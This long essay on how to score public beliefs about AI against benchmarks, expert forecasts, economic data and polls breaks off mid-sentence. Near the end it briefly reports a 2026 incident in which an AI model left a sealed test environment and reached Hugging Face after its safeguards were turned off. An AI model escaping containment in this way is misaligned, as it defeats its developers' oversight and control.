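AI's benchmark scores have improved far faster than productivity or employment statistics have changed. One possible explanation is that benchmarks overstate how useful AI is, because a system can pass well-defined, automatically marked tasks and still write code that an experienced colleague would reject. Another is that the ability is real, but slow adoption and the need to review AI's output and reorganise work hold back its effects.

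A simple calculation shows why the second reading is plausible. Suppose a team spends 40 hours of a 100-hour project writing code and 60 hours on planning, review and testing. If AI makes coding twice as fast, the project takes 20 + 60 = 80 hours, and the team can finish 25% more projects. If coding took no time, the team could finish only 67% more. According to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton's more detailed model of this effect projects that software output will rise by 58% by 2031 and then level off if review stays at its current speed, but by 341% if review speeds up as much as coding.

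Electrification is the usual historical precedent. Early adopters often replaced a factory's steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else as it was, so they gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

There is some evidence of a similar delay with AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census data on US manufacturers from 2017 and 2021 and found that industrial AI reduced productivity and profits at first and raised them later. The early losses were concentrated among older businesses. The data predate today's AI systems, so they support the idea of a delay but can't show how long this one will last.

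Code review data offers some support for both readings. In the November results, code waited 60% longer for a reviewer, so agents are producing more code than people have time to check. Each review also took 58% longer, and reviewers left 39% more comments per change. A shortage of time alone wouldn't make each review longer, so the code probably also needs more work. Bug reports didn't rise significantly, which suggests that reviewers were catching most of the additional problems.

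Two kinds of study could further distinguish the two readings. In the first, reviewers would judge code without knowing whether a person or an AI system wrote it. If they accepted both equally often, the bottleneck would be their time rather than the quality of the AI's code. The second would compare firms that use the same agents in the same month but started using agents at different times. If firms with two years' experience gained much more than firms with two months', reorganisation would matter a lot. If experience made no difference and output jumped whenever a better model came out, the models' limits would be the main constraint.

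Young companies provide another test because they have no old routines to change. If AI is as capable as benchmarks suggest, companies built around it from the start should be pulling ahead of older rivals in finished products per employee. If they aren't, slow reorganisation becomes a weaker explanation for the gap between benchmark results and productivity.

### What economists expect from rapid progress

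Economists also disagree on this question when they make forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Participants forecast the US economy first without any assumption about AI progress, and then assuming that AI progresses rapidly and surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. On average, economists gave a 14% chance that a panel of experts would judge this scenario the best match for 2030, and the public gave 18%.

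| Group | Yearly GDP growth, 2045–49 | The same, after rapid progress | Labour force participation, 2050 | The same, after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

All the median forecasts are far below the 30% annual growth that some researchers have discussed. For 2025–29, the groups' medians ranged from 3.3% to 3.7% assuming rapid AI progress. Economists mostly expected slow adoption to limit AI's effect, and many mentioned electrification, cars and personal computers.

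The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was about 62% at the time of the survey. To estimate AI's share of the decline, Karger and colleagues subtracted the economists' forecast for rapid progress (55.0%) from their forecast for slow progress (59.2%). The difference of 4.2 points, applied to 270 million adults, is about 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million.

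Yet the same economists expected an unemployment rate of only 6% in 2050 after rapid progress. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so it can stay low while millions leave the labour force. A layperson who says AI will put millions out of work could therefore be wrong by the unemployment rate but right by the participation rate.

The survey's public respondents also expected more people to be in the labour force in 2050 than economists did, with or without rapid progress, which complicates the claim that the public is too gloomy about jobs. But these respondents had spent hours on the questions and had seen historical data, so they may not think like people who answer a quick poll.

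How accurate the public's forecast of AI use at work looks depends on which expert panel it is scored against. The median economist expected generative AI to assist 10.1% of work hours in 2030. LEAP's public median was 10%, almost the same as the economists' figure but far below the 18% that LEAP's experts forecast. The two expert forecasts aren't fully comparable, because the surveys gave different starting figures for 2024 (3.35% for the economists and 2% for LEAP).

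### Where the disagreement lies

Karger and colleagues also asked whether economists disagree because they expect different rates of AI progress or because they expect different effects from the same progress. An earlier analysis by Cunningham (2025) had concluded that it was mainly the rate of progress. To test this, they pooled the economists' forecasts and split the variance. If *G* is GDP growth and *S* is the AI scenario, then:

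Var(*G*) = E[Var(*G* | *S*)] + Var(E[*G* | *S*])

The first term is the average variance that remains when the scenario is known, and the second is the variance that comes from not knowing the scenario. Each term can be divided into individual economists' uncertainty and disagreement among economists.

| Source of variance in economists' forecasts of GDP growth for 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
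| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Individual uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3% |

Disagreement accounts for 16.4% of the variance, and nearly all of that disagreement is about what AI would do to the economy. Two economists can therefore agree on how capable AI will be in 2030 and still expect very different economic growth.

However, this result depends heavily on these economists' modest growth expectations. If rapid progress has a 14% chance and adds about one percentage point to growth, it contributes 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or 0.12, to the variance. That is around 5% of the total of about 2.23, which matches the published figure. If rapid progress added ten points instead, its contribution would be 100 times larger, or about 85% of the new total. Among people who expect explosive growth from capable AI, the rate of progress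 could easily be the main disagreement.

The sample may also have missed such people. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and only 147 finished the survey. They acknowledge that participants may have stayed too close to the historical data on the screen, and that two people could imagine different AI abilities from the same scenario. Their disagreement about AI would then count as disagreement about economics.

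### What economic data can score

Beliefs about current use are the easiest to score, as long as each is matched to the right question. Near-term forecasts of adoption are almost as easy, and firms' own plans are a useful comparison. In the third quarter of 2023, according to TechInformed, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. By late 2025 their forecasts were more accurate. Just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. A layperson who predicted 40% for the same survey would have been clearly wrong.

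Jobs data can refute extreme claims about the present. Since April 2023, the US has gained about 3.7 million jobs overall, so AI hasn't caused a general collapse in employment. But the data can't yet show whether AI has kept a few hundred thousand graduates from getting their first job, or none.

Beliefs about the future are harder to score because economic data lag behind the technology. Manufacturers' records from 2021 were out of date by the time a study using them appeared in 2025, because the tools had changed. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* points out that standard labour statistics can be slow to pick up the jobs that new technologies create. Early figures may therefore show losses in familiar occupations before they show gains in new ones. If electrification is a fair guide, much of AI's effect will arrive only after firms reorganise.

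Weak economic effects so far are only modest evidence against large effects later. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI will transform the economy by 2040 and that it never will. They might expect an 80% chance of seeing only small effects by 2026 if the transformation is coming, and a 98% chance if it isn't. Seeing only small effects should then lower their probability of transformation from 50% to about 45%.

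## Combining standards that conflict

Two standards conflict only if they imply different answers to the same question. AI's benchmark scores have risen fast while productivity and employment have hardly moved, but these results don't conflict because they measure different things. Sarma and colleagues separate three subjects a forecast might have: what AI can do, how widely people deploy it, and how far it transforms society. METR's 27-hour time horizon measures ability, while the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, 5.7%, measures deployment, so both figures can be right.

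Even two tests of ability can measure different things. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. The index compares models with each other, so a model can score higher than the rest and still fall short of a fixed requirement like the one Hong used.

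Some of the gap between METR's horizons and companies' internal data is also of this kind. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Naam puts the horizon for real work at 80% success at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic marking, which employees' requests often lack. The same system could therefore have a horizon of three hours on METR's tasks and 16 minutes on a company's. But if one person uses METR's figures and another uses OpenAI's to predict when AI will run a research project alone, their predictions will conflict.

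Clearer definitions won't remove every disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and have the same data often reach very different conclusions.

### Eight-hour software tasks

The conflict in LEAP's spring 2026 survey is harder to explain away. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster gave a 50% chance by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

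METR's trend implies a much earlier date. The record on 8 May was 3 hours and 6 minutes, or 3.1 hours, so the number of doublings still needed was:

log₂(8 / 3.1) ≈ 1.37

If the doubling time is 3.6 months, reaching the threshold takes 4.9 months, until early October 2026. If it is seven months, reaching the threshold takes 9.6 months, until late February 2027. The doubling time would have to lengthen to about 19 months for the threshold to be reached in mid-2028, to three years for mid-2030, and to about eight years for mid-2037.

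Most respondents probably answered when the longest horizon was still 1.5 hours, before the May record. But even the seven-month trend, continued from that point, would have reached eight hours in September 2027, and the respondents' own short-term forecasts imply about the same date.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Eight hours, if growth continued at that pace | Median date given for eight hours |
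|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | December 2027 | 2037 |

Only the superforecasters' two answers fit together reasonably well. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown after 2026, or they may have answered each question without checking it against the other. (The two medians may also come from different people.)

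Some of the conflict may also come from the question's wording. "Tasks requiring 8 hours or more" could mean tasks of about eight hours, or all tasks of at least that length, including those that take a month. An AI system would need a far longer horizon to succeed at 80% of the second group. An expert who read the question that way could accept METR's trend and still answer 2030.

It isn't clear whether AI has already crossed the threshold. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's original series ended with the May result. Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours in November, but that is for 50% success on new tasks, and Faisal says most of the human completion times for those tasks are estimates. We can roughly convert it to 80% success using the ratio between the two horizons for earlier models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizons as 25 minutes at 80% and 2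 hours 17 minutes at 50%. METR's published figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%.

| Model | 80% horizon as a share of its 50% horizon | Same share of 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 6.9 hours |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 2.6 hours |

On all three ratios, the best public models were still 0.2 to 1.6 doublings short of eight hours in November 2026. Even at seven months per doubling, they would reach eight hours by the autumn of 2027.

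Errors in the human times have a fairly small effect here. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would lengthen horizons by 28–47%. That would raise the May record to between 4.0 and 4.6 hours and bring the eight-hour date forward by one to four months.

Extrapolations can also be too fast. A reply to tdo's post pointed out that an accelerating curve from *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but the record was only 3.1 hours the following May. The trend is a good reason to expect the threshold to be reached before 2028, but it doesn't make that certain.

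### Pooling the probabilities

A critic who wants a single standard can combine the probabilities that several sources give to the same event. The linear pool is a weighted average:

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

The logarithmic pool multiplies the odds instead, after raising each to the power of its weight:

*P* / (1 − *P*) = [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)]^*w*₁ × … × [*p*ₙ / (1 − *p*ₙ)]^*w*ₙ

The weights in both formulas add up to 1. Suppose we want the probability that a public model reaches an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2027. The medians don't fix a probability for that date, so these figures are invented: 95% from the trend, 45% from superforecasters and 30% from experts. With equal weights, the linear pool is 57%. The three odds are 19, 0.82 and 0.43, and their product is 6.66. The cube root of that is 1.88, so the logarithmic pool is 1.88 / 2.88, or 65%.

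The logarithmic pool is higher because it gives more influence to probabilities near 0% or 100%. If the experts said 0%, the logarithmic pool would be 0% whatever the superforecasters and the trend implied. The linear pool avoids this, but it tends to be too close to 50% when the sources have different evidence. Witkowski and colleagues corrected this fault in their crowd's average.

Whatever the outcome, the linear pool's Brier score is lower, and therefore better, than the average of its sources' scores by the variance of their forecasts. If a model reaches eight hours in time, the three sources score 0.0025, 0.3025 and 0.49, which average 0.265, while the pool scores 0.188. If no model does, the average is 0.398 and the pool scores 0.321. The difference is 0.077 in both cases. The pool can still do much worse than the best source, but nobody knows in advance which source that will be.

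Equal weights ignore track records. One way to include them is to multiply each source's weight by the probability it assigned to what happened. Specialists in the 2022 tournament gave an 8.6% chance to AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI did reach it, so that result alone would multiply the ratio of the specialists' weight to the superforecasters' by 3.7. Using all four AI results from that tournament would multiply the ratio by about 65.

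A critic who used those weights in spring 2026 would have almost ignored the superforecasters, whose date for eight-hour tasks was closer to the trend than the experts' date. The rule treats the four results as independent and doesn't account for what forecasters learn from their misses. Counting the four as one result would reduce the ratio to 2.8 to one, which seems more sensible for such a short record.

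Sources that draw on each other cause a similar problem. Cotra reached the 24-hour forecast for the end of 2026 by adjusting METR's trend upwards. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". If a critic pools METR's trend, Cotra and the AI Futures Project as three separate sources, METR's data will count roughly three times.

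Suppose the critic in the invented example adds a fourth source, a forecaster who only extrapolated METR's trend and also says 95%. With equal weights, the linear pool rises from 57% to 66% and the logarithmic pool from 65% to 77%, even though the forecast adds no new information. The forecaster and the trend should therefore share the weight of a single source.

Most dependence is only partial. If *n* sources have errors of the same typical size, and each pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent sources:

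*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Four sources with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Sarma and colleagues find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and they consider the signal stronger because the methods are independent. But people who answer surveys and people who trade on markets often read the same charts, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three separate methods would provide.

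### The range test

A critic can use a weaker test that doesn't require weighting the standards, which is to check whether a person's probability is below all the credible standards or above all of them. If it is, moving it to the nearest standard improves its squared-error score against every one of them.

To see why, let *L* be the lowest standard, *p* a belief below it and *q* any standard on the list. The improvement from moving *p* up to *L* is:

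(*q* − *p*)² − (*q* − *L*)² = (*L* − *p*)(2*q* − *L* − *p*)

Since *q* is at least *L*, the second bracket is at least *L* − *p*, so the improvement is at least (*L* − *p*)². The same reasoning applies at the upper edge. Inside the range, moving towards one edge means moving away from the other, which worsens the score against at least one standard.

| Belief | Penalty against 30% | Penalty against 45% | Penalty against 95% |
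|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| 60% | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Someone who raises their estimate from 10% to 30% scores better against all three standards. Raising it from 60% to 70% improves the score against the 95% standard but worsens it against the other two, so we can't use the test to fault someone who says 60%.

The move also improves the expected Brier score if the true chance is anywhere between the edges, but the actual score can still be worse. If no model reaches eight hours by the deadline, a forecast of 10% gets a penalty of 0.01 and a forecast of 30% gets 0.09.

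On LEAP's question, the public's median fails the test. The median expert gives even odds by 2030, while the superforecasters' dates and METR's trend imply better than even odds. Someone whose median is 2037 must give less than even odds by 2030, and would score better against all three standards by raising that probability to 50%. A median of 2029 falls within the range of the three standards.

The test can fail if all the standards share a bias. Moving a belief from 10% to 30% improves the expected score only if the true chance is above the midpoint, 20%. If every standard is too optimistic and the true chance is 5%, the move raises the expected penalty from 0.0025 to 0.0625, excluding the part that comes from the randomness of the outcome.

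Benchmarks could easily create such a bias. Epoch AI found that the acceleration it measured was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which AI companies target and where computers can check the answers. That isn't a problem for a forecast about METR's tasks. But someone who says "2037" may be thinking of a full day's work in an ordinary job, while the expert forecasts, superforecaster forecasts and trend in this example all concern software tasks.

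The horizon in OpenAI's internal data would have to grow 30-fold, or double 4.9 times, to go from 16 minutes to eight hours. Starting in October 2026, that would take until spring 2028 if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months and until August 2029 if it doubled every seven. Naam found that the internal horizon was growing much more slowly than in the extrapolations, so even later dates are plausible, and 2037 is harder to dismiss for real work.

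People can also skew the result by choosing which forecasters to include. The public's forecast for driverless cars lies between the superforecasters' and the experts', so a critic who leaves out the superforecasters can report that the public underrates the technology. Someone who wants to protect the public can add a commentator who is sure that AI progress has ended, and then even the most sceptical beliefs will pass.

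Listing individual experts instead of their median widens the range as well, enough to include the public's forecast for AI-assisted work hours.

To guard against this, critics should decide what makes a standard credible before they see the result it gives, for example by requiring a record on similar questions. They should also repeat the test with each standard left out in turn. In the eight-hour case, 2037 stays outside the range whichever standard is removed. But 2029 is inside the range only because of the experts' estimate of 2030, so a critic shouldn't give that pass much weight.

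### Is there anything to calibrate to?

Experts, markets and trends have all been wrong before, which is a reason to score the public's beliefs only against outcomes. But that means waiting, and people must choose careers and pass laws before the outcomes arrive. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for plausible threats without waiting for agreement on how likely they are.

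Someone who prefers to wait can accept this, because people can act on a forecast without telling those who disagree that they have made a mistake. That is a fair reply for AI in 2040. It is less convincing for eight-hour software tasks, because a person who doesn't expect AI to do them until 2037 needs a reason to think growth will nearly stop, and a critic can ask for that reason today.

Supporters of pooling think a weighted combination is a good enough target. They can cite a mix of superforecasters and Polymarket that beat either one alone, and the 2022 tournament, where the median forecast was clearly more accurate than the typical participant's. But combining the same three probabilities gave 57% or 65% depending on the formula, and double counting raised the result to 77%, so a critic could pick whichever version made the public look worst.

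Supporters reply that critics should fix the formula and weights in advance, using questions that have already resolved. They can add that choosing 57% or 65% makes little difference when judging someone who says 5%. This seems right for events a few months away, but too few long-range questions have resolved to learn the weights for AI in 2040.

Others accept only a range. Sarma and colleagues lean this way when they advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of as point estimates to optimise around. One objection is that a range can be too lenient. In the invented example, everyone from 30% to 95% passes, including people who would make opposite decisions. Defenders can answer that a wide range reflects weak evidence, and that people who need a single number can still choose one without calling other people's numbers wrong.

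A sharp edge to the range is also somewhat arbitrary, since 29% fails and 30% passes. The size of the guaranteed improvement helps distinguish small misses from large ones. It is only 0.0001 for someone one percentage point outside the range but 0.04 for someone 20 points outside, so a critic can reasonably ignore the first miss and object to the second.

For some questions, even a range may be unjustified. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this about human extinction from AI in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the path of an asteroid. But there are no past cases of extinction from AI, and no accepted theory for calculating its probability. That leaves forecasters' personal judgement, which nobody has been able to test on events of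 this kind.

Scoring can't provide much of a test either. Suppose the true chance is 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. Their expected Brier scores differ by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. Detecting this difference would take a very large number of similar cases. Success on easier questions can't replace those cases, since accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost uncorrelated with participants' views on extinction.

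The main objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, and one that refuses to consider any probability may end up acting as if the risk were zero. But governments can need a probability without having the evidence to estimate it. They can also choose precautions that would be worthwhile across a wide range of probabilities, such as better monitoring of AI systems.

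That reply seems sound, but it limits sceptics as much as worried people. If no probability of extinction is well founded, a critic can't use one to show that the public worries too much or too little.

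## What a defensible lay view would say

Pollsters often asked Americans about AI in 2026, but much of what they measured was worry, which no forecast can show to be right or wrong. In June, Pew Research Center asked people how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. 52% were "more concerned than excited", 9% were "more excited than concerned" and 37% felt both equally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the concerned share was 37% in 2021.

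Commentators sometimes treat such answers as doubt about the technology. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026) cites the Pew poll as evidence that "AI skepticism" is soaring. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also describes Americans as deeply sceptical of AI, but it means they are sceptical about AI's expected impact, not its abilities. Some people expect harm because they think AI is powerful, so a poll about concern can't show whether the public overrates or underrates what AI can do.

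### Worries and preferences

The statement "AI is developing too fast" is mostly a preference rather than a claim about speed. Two people could forecast the same progress and still disagree about whether it is too fast, because one cares more about new medicines and the other about jobs. In an October poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center, 64% of Americans said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Earlier in the year, Pew Research Center found 63% saying "too fast" (2026, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*), and YouGov (2026) found 65%.

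But preferences often rest on forecasts, which can be scored. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who imagines self-driving trucks running day and night along Interstate 35 and taking jobs like his. There is no standard for how much he should mind that, but somebody could check a forecast that driverless trucks will carry a fifth of the freight on that road by 2035.

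How worried people are also doesn't show how likely they think a disaster is. In September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But when YouGov asked whether everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. These answers are compatible, because someone who gives a disaster a 3% chance can reasonably be very concerned about it.

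### Questions about facts

Some polls ask about facts, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. In YouGov's poll of late May and early June, 43% said AI's thinking and reasoning abilities were worse than humans', 21% said about the same and 17% said better. In July, YouGov asked whether AI could think better or worse than the *average person*, and 29% said worse, 25% about the same and 33% better.

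So many people are unlikely to have changed their minds in seven weeks. The word "humans" may have made some respondents think of experts, while the July question specified whom to compare AI with. A critic could use the first poll to argue that the public underrates AI, and the second to argue that it doesn't. The July poll also asked about separate abilities, which gives a clearer picture. More people thought AI was better than humans at answering factual questions than thought it was worse (44% to 18%), but more thought it was worse at answering questions that require creativity (37% to 25%).

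The answer options also affect the results. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. Gallup added a third option, equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose, while 39% expected more harm and 9% more good (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). The two questions aren't identical, but most of the drop from 34% to 9% probably comes from the middle option. The direction of opinion is more consistent than the percentages. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026).

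In a Gallup poll, 79% said AI would reduce the number of US jobs within 10 years, while 71% told Pew the same about the next 20 years. CBS News (2026) gave no date and got 65%. Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 14% did. Of those who gave Pew a definite answer, 83% (71/86) expected fewer jobs. A better question would ask for the probability that fewer Americans will have jobs at the end of 2036 than today, which the official employment count could settle.

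A single answer is also a noisy measure of what a person believes. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the US over the next 10 years changed little between the spring and summer surveys, from 42% to 39%. But the correlation between the same person's two answers was only 0.64, which means many people changed their answers in opposite directions.

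### Six common statements

The statements in this table often come up in arguments about AI. Each needs a different standard, and only some can be settled now.

| Statement | Standard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot do serious intellectual work | Results already achieved | Contradicted |
| AI progress has stalled | Benchmark trends up to now | Contradicted |
| AI has so far changed the whole economy little | Economic data | Supported |
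| Company leaders exaggerate | Their past predictions | Supported for deadlines |
| Human-level AI is decades away | The range of expert forecasts | Undetermined |
| AI is overhyped | None, until the claim is more specific | Too vague to score |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a very strong counterexample to the claim that AI cannot do serious work, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. The claim is about whether AI can do such work, not whether it can do it alone, so it is still refuted if a sceptic replies that a mathematician guided the search.

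A weaker statement, that AI can't be trusted with serious work unsupervised, is much easier to defend. None of the six models that Hong tested on Epoch AI's own work met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Many people who seem to hold the strong view may hold the weaker one. In April, 52% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that they had little or no trust in AI to create original ideas. Trust depends on how often AI succeeds as well as on whether it ever can, so the poll doesn't show that half the country is wrong about AI's abilities.

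The claim that progress has stalled is about the past and present, so it can be checked without extrapolation. The top FrontierMath score rose from about 19% to 94% in little more than a year, and METR's time horizons also kept growing. A stall would mean something like a full year in which no new model beat the best horizon on the same tasks. This evidence comes mainly from software and mathematics, so someone whose chatbot makes the same mistakes with their tax return as it did last year may be right that it hasn't improved at that task. Few Americans seem to think progress has stalled, since a slight majority told Quinnipiac University Poll in March that AI was developing faster than they had expected.

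The statement about the economy is right as long as it keeps the words "so far" and "whole". Generative AI assisted under 6% of US work hours at the end of 2025, and total employment has kept growing. It is not known whether AI has already taken first jobs away from junior office workers. A person can also consistently think that AI has changed little so far and will destroy many jobs by 2046.

Leaders' deadlines have tended to slip. Todd's rule of thumb implies multiplying a promised wait by one to three, so if a chief executive promises a product in a year, it is sensible to expect it in one to three years. The rule comes from short-range promises and may not hold for longer-range forecasts, such as Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so.

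In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) criticizes that forecast, among other things, and argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. The record on AI's abilities suggests otherwise, since AI experts expected too little progress but were still more accurate than superforecasters or the public. Ball's argument is stronger on extinction and consciousness, where insiders have no track record.

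"Exaggerate" can also imply dishonesty, which a forecasting record can't establish. Ball thinks many people who make extreme claims sincerely believe them. According to Understanding AI, Karpathy blamed unrealistic promises on the need to raise money when he was interviewed about AI agents. Forecasts also can't settle whether the 74% of Americans who told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders are right, because a person can forecast accurately and still be untrustworthy.

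### Decades away

"Human-level AI is decades away" needs a definition and a date to be scored. Here, "human-level AI" means AGI as LEAP defines it, and "decades away" means 2046 or later. The median expert forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in spring 2026 imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. A straight line between those two dates gives about 33% by 2046, so someone who shared these forecasts would give the statement about a two-in-three chance of being true.

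Lifland and colleagues would give it a much lower probability, since they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Both groups have made bad forecasts about AI before, and nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI itself. So a layperson can think the statement more likely true than false, or the reverse, but the evidence doesn't support saying "certainly" either way.

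The same sources give a rough range for 2040. The experts' figures imply about 22% by then. Ege Erdil's median for full automation, a harder test, is 2040, so he gives even odds of that by then. Lifland and colleagues give 35–65% before 2028, so their figure for 2040 must be at least that high, and is probably a good deal higher. A range of 20% to 80% covers most of this disagreement.

### Making "overhyped" scorable

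None of the polls above included a question on whether AI is overhyped. The closest is YouGov's February question about whether companies invest too much in it, but "too much" could mean too much for shareholders, for electricity bills or for society. We can score the claim that AI is overhyped only if we know whose expectations were too high, what they expected and by when. The four versions below include all three.

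| Version of "AI is overhyped" | What would settle it | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders' deadlines have usually been too early | Dates of the promised results | Supported |
| The typical forecast made in 2025 for AI's mathematical ability was too high | Scores and proofs since then | Contradicted |
| The leading AI companies' revenue will fall short of the $225 billion forecast for the end of 2026 | The companies' figures | Open for a few more weeks |
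| AI companies' shares will return less than the rest of the market over the next five years | Share prices and dividends | Open until the end of 2031 |

A person could accept three of these claims and reject the second without contradiction, so asking which claim someone means is more useful than arguing about whether AI is overhyped.

### Habits a layperson can afford

Asking "which claim do you mean?" takes no effort or expertise, and it helps with news stories as well. In 2026, an OpenAI model that was supposed to stay in a sealed test environment got out and gained access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Many reports said it had "gone rogue". Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that the engineers had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. They could also have switched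 it off at any time if they had been paying attention. The reports were right if "rogue" means that the model did something its makers didn't want, but wrong if it means that nobody could have stopped it.

Current facts, where available, should come before forecasts. A layperson who wants to know whether AI is taking over office work can look up how many hours of work it assists before reading predictions for 2035. This also guards against mistaking a vivid prediction for something that has already happened. But current facts go out of date quickly, so it helps to check when they were measured and on which model.

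A range of dates is more honest than a single year, and its width should depend on the question. The range has to be very wide for human-level AI but can be much narrower for eight-hour software tasks, because even a seven-month doubling time would bring the best public models to 80% success on those tasks by the autumn of 2027. An 80–90% probability that they reach that level by the end of 2027 leaves some room for a slowdown or a change in the tests.

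It also helps to decide in advance which named result would change one's mind, and by how much. Suppose someone is equally inclined towards a fast view, which gives AI that can automate all white-collar work a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, and a slow view, which gives it 2%. If 2028 begins without such AI, the probability of the fast view should fall to:

(0.5 × 0.50) / (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 34%

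That is a real change, but it falls well short of proving that the fast view was foolish. If the AI does arrive, the probability rises to about 96%. People who don't write down something like this can easily treat every result as confirmation of what they already thought.

### Can laypeople follow the evidence?

An obvious objection is that most people can't follow the evidence. They can't check a 17-million-line proof or tell whether a benchmark leaked into a model's training data. In a Gallup poll, 70% of Americans said they were somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, but this may only show that they feel confident.

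But the habits above mostly require checking whether independent experts have confirmed a result, which is far easier than checking the result itself. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians had done so by the next day. Laypeople also do reasonably well when given the relevant facts. LEAP's public respondents saw the current record for METR's 80% time horizon, and their median forecast for the end of 2026 was close to the experts'. They fell far behind the experts only when asked to date a more distant milestone.

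Poll respondents also seem to judge AI's effects separately instead of just expressing a general mood. In the Annenberg surveys, 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research over the next 10 years and 16% expected a negative one, while for jobs, 12% expected a positive impact and 58% a negative one. Respondents could still be wrong about either effect.

The objection is stronger when experts disagree about technical questions, such as how far progress on tidy tasks carries over to messy ones. A layperson can't resolve that dispute and shouldn't try to pick a winner, but they can still ask how someone reached an estimate. Ball complains that nobody seemed curious how Evan Hubinger of Anthropic reached his estimate of at least a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. Anyone could have asked, and even "it's my personal judgement" would have been an informative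 answer.

### Does a wide range excuse any belief?

A range of 20% to 80% for human-level AI by 2040 is wide because the evidence is weak, but it doesn't make every belief defensible. It excludes estimates of 2% and 99%, and people who give each of these estimates are easy to find.

A wide range of defensible answers to one question doesn't imply a wide range for others. Uncertainty about 2040 doesn't justify saying that AI can't do serious mathematics or that it has already caused mass unemployment. The credible standards disagreed on the date for eight-hour software tasks, but the LEAP public's median, 2037, still fell outside their range.

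People can misuse ranges by making them too wide to be wrong. If someone gives 80% ranges for 50 quantities and all 50 results fall inside, the ranges were too wide, since about ten should have fallen outside. A layperson won't keep a record of 50 forecasts, but can at least check whether any possible news in the next two years would change their range. If none would, they aren't really basing it on evidence.

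### A model lay view

Someone who applied all this in December 2026 might say:

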